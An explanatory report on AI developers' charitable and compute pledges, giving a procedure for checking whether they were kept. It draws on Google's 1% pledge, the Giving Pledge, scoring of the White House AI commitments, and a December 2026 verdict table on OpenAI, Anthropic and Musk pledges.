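A promise that nobody can change may outlive its purpose. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil-company stock worth about $10 million to charity in Marin County, a prosperous area north of San Francisco. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and the gift grew to about $260 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed it, asked a court for permission to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. The court refused in 1986 because Marin still had needs that the money could meet. Judges generally rewrite a charitable purpose only when it has become impossible, impractical or wasteful, not just because the money could be better used elsewhere.

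An AI pledge could go wrong in the same way, and much faster. If a developer had irrevocably pledged its stock in 2019 to retraining lorry drivers displaced by self-driving vehicles, it would have prepared for the wrong job losses, since programmers and office workers now look more exposed. A pledge to fund one safety research technique could become useless within a few years.

But a developer can fix the amount of a pledge while leaving its purpose flexible. Suppose Larch promises $100 million, and there is a 40% chance that a later chief executive will cancel the pledge if it is revocable. The expected value of a revocable pledge is then $60 million. If Larch makes the pledge irrevocable for one fixed purpose, and there is a 30% chance that the purpose will lose half of its value, the expected value is $85 million. If the pledge is irrevocable but an independent body can redirect the money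 when the purpose loses value, the expected value is close to $100 million.

Larch's contract could fix the number of shares and the dates, and permanently bar anything from returning to the company. A panel with no ties to Larch could replace a recipient by a two-thirds vote, after 90 days' public notice and with written reasons. Larch could propose a change but not vote on it. If it were short of cash, it could postpone a payment for up to two years, with interest.

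The panel might make poor choices too. Larch could limit the damage by stating a broad purpose, such as reducing the harm AI does to people outside the company, and letting the attorney general sue if the panel strays from it. It could also bar the panel from redirecting more than a fifth of the remaining money in any year, so that recipients have time to object and find other funding.

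## Checking whether a pledge has been kept

Even a binding contract is of little use if nobody notices that a payment is missing. A named charity would notice if Larch failed to pay it $5 million, but most AI pledges name no recipient. Journalists, researchers and other donors then have to use public documents to check whether the company paid. They should work out what a company owes before looking at what it paid, because it is easy to pick a convenient interpretation of the pledge afterwards.

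### The procedure

1. Archive the original wording with its date, and save a copy on an independent site such as the Internet Archive. Add every later version.
2. Fix the base and the period. Write down what the percentage applies to and the first and last day it covers, and note anything the promise omits.
3. List every meaning that a reasonable reader could have given the words on the day of the announcement. Leave out meanings that the company suggested later.
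4. Calculate the amount due under each reading.
5. Trace the money until it reaches the people who do the promised work or need the promised help. Money sitting in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund has not arrived yet.
6. Return one of the four verdicts in the table.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Kept | The money that has arrived covers the amount due under every reading |
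| Broken | The deadline has passed and the money falls short under every reading |
| Not yet due | The deadline or trigger is still ahead |
| Cannot be checked | Records are missing, the readings give different answers, or the pledge is unfinished and has no deadline |

Suppose a developer called Larch promises to give "1% of our profits for 2027 to 2029" to independent safety research by June 2030. It owes $3 million if "profits" means operating profit and $2.1 million if it means net profit. In 2030 Larch announces that it has given $4 million. A checker finds that $2.3 million went to two laboratories and $1.2 million to a donor-advised fund, while the other $0.5 million was free use of Larch's own model. Only the $2.3 million has reached safety research as money. That amount is enough if the pledge meant net profit but not if it meant operating profit, so the checker cannot tell whether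 Larch kept its pledge.

This rule lets a company avoid the verdict "broken" by wording its pledge vaguely. A checker could instead interpret an ambiguous pledge against the company, as courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it. But an accusation of breaking a promise should still be justified after the company's best reply. It seems better to publish the shortfall under each reading, here $0.7 million or zero, and let readers judge more strictly if they wish.

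### What each document can show

| Document | What it is good for | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Original wording, share counts, large gifts | Who finally received the money |
| Audited accounts | The profit or revenue behind the amount due | Anything outside the accounts, such as chip-hours |
| Nonprofit tax returns | The recipient and amount of each grant | Recent grants, or gifts from a company's own LLC |
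| Grant databases | Searching many returns and published grant lists at once | Grants that nobody has reported |
| Public-benefit reports | The company's own account of its progress | Whatever the company leaves out |
| Staff testimony | Events inside the company, such as refused requests for chips | Exact totals |

Google's *Form 10-K* for 2005, its annual report to investors, records a "non-refundable" cash contribution of $90 million to the Google Foundation. This is good evidence that the money left Google, but it doesn't show which charities the Foundation later paid.

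Tax returns can show which organizations received the money. The 2024 return of OpenAI's nonprofit lists $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley for superalignment research, and $1 million to an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute, which later disbanded, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Berkeley does the research itself, but the Meridian grant went to an administrator, so a checker would need the fund's records to identify the researchers.

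These tax returns also arrive late and contain little information about results. The press reported on the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 return only in December 2026, so a grant from January 2025 could have remained unknown to the public for nearly two years. Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, cautions in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) that tax forms are a poor way to show whether OpenAI's products serve humanity, which matters as much to its mission as the grants do.

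Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The directors choose the standards, and the law doesn't require an outside check. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told the Associated Press that he expects Anthropic to disclose much more information in response to investors' questions once it is listed.

Former employees may be the only source for checking a promise of computing power, but their silence can mislead. Kahn reported in 2024 that departing OpenAI staff had to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that term and was changing it. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its figures should state in the pledge that current and former staff may discuss them with a checker.

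### Google's 1% of stock and profits

Google's 2004 pledge is the closest precedent to Anthropic's, because Google also promised stock just before going public. Its *Founders' IPO Letter* said the company intended to give its new foundation "employee time and approximately 1% of Google’s equity and profits in some form". The sentence set no deadline, and "in some form" could cover almost anything.

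The following year, Sheryl Sandberg, then a Google vice president, made the promise much more precise in *About Google.org* (Sandberg, 2005). She said Google would donate or invest the value of 3 million shares over up to 20 years, plus 1% of each year's profit. The shares were then worth more than $900 million, while 1% of the 2004 profit would have been about $4 million (NextBillion, 2005).

Google also widened the list of recipients. After the $90 million gift, it expected to give the Foundation nothing more for the foreseeable future. In Search Engine Watch's *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google* (2006), the company explained that the 1% would now pay for all Google.org activities, including its own projects and investments in businesses, neither of which the 2004 letter had mentioned.

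The 20 years ended in October 2025. Google's stock has split twice since 2005, so the original 3 million shares would now be 120 million. Google, and later its parent Alphabet, reported about $540 billion in net profit for 2005 to 2024, and 1% of that is $5.4 billion. The amount due for the stock depends heavily on when Google was supposed to give it. The middle row uses approximate average prices for each year.

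| Timing of the stock gift | Value of the stock | Total with 1% of profit |
|---|---|---|
| All in October 2005 | $0.9 billion | $6.3 billion |
| The same number of shares every year | About $7 billion | About $12 billion |
| All in October 2025 | About $30 billion | About $35 billion |

Google.org's *Impact Report 2025* (2025) quotes the 1% promise in its opening letter and says that Google.org and Google's employees have given nearly $6 billion since 2004. The letter doesn't give the value of the promised 1%. The cash is enough to cover 1% of profits, but the remainder is less than the promised shares were worth in 2005. The total also includes employees' own donations, although the founders had promised employees' time, not their money.

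Google.org separately claims $18 billion in donated products, including free advertising, which Sandberg had listed among its projects. The total is $24 billion, twice the middle figure, if those products count at Google's valuation, and $6 billion, half the middle figure, if they are excluded. The profit part of the promise therefore looks kept, but the stock part cannot be checked.

Google has also changed the period its reported total covers. In 2024, it reported nearly $6 billion in cash funding "in the last 10 years alone". Google (2025) reported nearly $6 billion since 2004. These statements could both be true only if the company had given very little in the first decade of that longer period, yet it set aside $184 million in 2010 alone, according to HuffPost's *Google's Philanthropy Branch Shifts Focus To Technical Engineering*.

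That $184 million supports Google's statement, reported in The New York Times' *Google Finds It Hard to Reinvent Philanthropy* (2011), that it was meeting its 1% goal. In 2010, 1% of profit was about $85 million and a twentieth of the promised shares was worth about $80 million, for a total of about $165 million. But by 2024, a twentieth of the shares was worth about $1 billion. A company that starts on schedule can fall far behind if its giving doesn't keep up with its share price.

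### What the Giving Pledge counts found

Signers of the Giving Pledge promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* examined the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010. For each living signer, it divided the amount given by the sum of that amount and the signer's current wealth. Only Laura and John Arnold had passed half, at 62%, with $4.76 billion given and $2.93 billion left.

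This formula penalizes people who give early if their remaining wealth later grows. If a founder with $20 billion gives away half, she scores 50%. If her remaining $10 billion then grows to $40 billion, her score drops to 20%. She owes more under the pledge, but the lower score doesn't show that she has become less generous.

Defenders usually point out, correctly, that signers may give by will, so the living ones haven't broken their pledges. Most of those pledges are best classed as "not yet due". Signers who have died provide a better test. The institute found that 8 of the 22 American signers who had died met their pledges and 13 did not, although some estates were still open. The signer missing from that count seems to be Chuck Feeney, who gave away his entire $8 billion fortune, so nine may have met their pledges.

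The 2010 signers gave an estimated $206 billion, 80% of it to private foundations, which can hold money for years. Defenders can point out that donors can't take this money back, and that the living signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, above the legal minimum of 5%. But the median counts small and large foundations equally, so it doesn't show how quickly most of the money is moving.

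The institute is a progressive think tank, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, and it wants higher taxes on wealth. Its summary also contains an error. It puts the combined wealth at death of the 22 signers who have died at $43.4 billion, but puts that of the 14 original signers among them at $59 billion. The institute has published its data, so others can correct such mistakes. Twenty-two people are too few to predict what any one founder will do, but the count suggests that signing a public pledge is weak evidence of eventual payment.

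### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions taken from the original text. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

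The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Anthropic got 80%, and Apple, which signed last, got 13.3%. The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, but only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept a promise and still scored zero because the researchers found no adequate published proof.

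Some scores were too generous. Companies whose models didn't produce images or sound automatically passed the questions about watermarking, which helped push that commitment's average to 92%. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although it had disbanded its Superalignment team seven months before the cutoff. A yes-or-no question can't measure how much research a company does. So 53% is best read as the share of questions for which companies had published adequate evidence, and it doesn't show that they kept about half of their promises.

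One company's score can also change an average noticeably. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its results section gives 22.9%. The entire difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the chart.

Anyone checking financial pledges should copy the method's strengths: using the original wording, having two people score separately, and publishing a reason for each answer. Wang and colleagues also suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but note that this doesn't prove the actions were sufficient.

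### Signs that a pledge is failing

The most common problem is a missing deadline, which lets a company describe a promise as work in progress for decades. A checker can ask the company for a date and publish its response, even if it refuses to give one.

A change in the base of a pledge is harder to spot because the percentage stays the same. Press accounts still differ on the base of the Anthropic founders' 80% pledge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* described it as 80% of their equity in September 2026, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* described it as 80% of their wealth a month later.

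Companies also reword promises without announcing it, as Altman did when he dropped "secured to date" from the compute pledge. An archived copy of the original makes the rewording easy to prove. Google, by contrast, announced in its first annual report after the IPO that its 1% would fund more than the Foundation.

OpenAI's compute pledge became much harder to track once the Superalignment team was gone, since nobody else had a clear claim to the chips. But the end of a team doesn't prove that the money has stopped. By 2011, most of Google.org's original experts had left, and it no longer made grants to nonprofits. Google was still giving through other parts of the company, and only 15% of the $184 million it gave for 2010 went to Google.org's projects.

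Donors can also announce money as given while it is still in an intermediate fund. A checker should record when the money enters and leaves the fund, and count it only once. Otherwise, a $10 million transfer to a foundation, followed by grants of the same $10 million, can look like $20 million of giving.

### Verdicts on the AI pledges

The table applies the procedure to the main pledges as they stood in early December 2026.

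| Pledge | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, for superintelligence alignment | Not yet due (July 2027) | Chip-hours used since July 2023, by project |
| OpenAI Foundation: first $50 million for community groups | Kept | A tax return confirming the last $9.5 million |
| OpenAI Foundation: another $50 million in 2026 | Not yet due (end of 2026) | Proof that the chosen groups have received the money |
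| OpenAI Foundation: at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | Not yet due (March 2027) | A full list of grants, with amounts approved and paid |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Cannot be checked | A deadline and a list of the grants that count |
| Anthropic: 5% of its shares for the fund | Cannot be checked | A deadline, and the dates of the stockholder vote and the transfer |
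| Anthropic: 2% more for each 50% rise in value | Cannot be checked | A rule that binds the board |
| Anthropic: matching employees' gifts of stock | Not yet due (depends on employees' gifts) | The number of shares employees gave at each matching rate |
| Anthropic's founders: 80% of their wealth or equity | Cannot be checked | A deadline, a settled base and a record of each founder's gifts |
| Elon Musk and SpaceX: two shares for each American child | Not yet due (June 2027) | Final rules on which children qualify |

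Only one pledge passes, and it is one of the smallest. The first $40.5 million that the OpenAI Foundation announced is consistent with the roughly $41 million in 2025 grants reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The evidence for the final $9.5 million is still the Foundation's own word, but the Foundation has named the recipients, so outsiders can ask them. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 groups for the second $50 million, so that round can be checked in the same way.

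None of the ten pledges is rated "broken", but that is not very reassuring. Four of them, including the three largest by amount, can't be checked, mostly because they have no deadline. Anthropic's shares have passed the first price step, but its board would not break a promise if it added nothing to the fund.

The Foundation's pledge to "invest" $1 billion within a year will be the first large test. If approving a grant counts as investing, its reported approvals already meet the target. If only payment counts, it has until 24 March 2027 to pay the rest.

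The compute pledge is harder to judge because, on some readings, several yearly instalments are already overdue. After July 2027, the developer can no longer say that most of the compute is still to come. If it hasn't published the chip-hours by then, the verdict should change to "cannot be checked".
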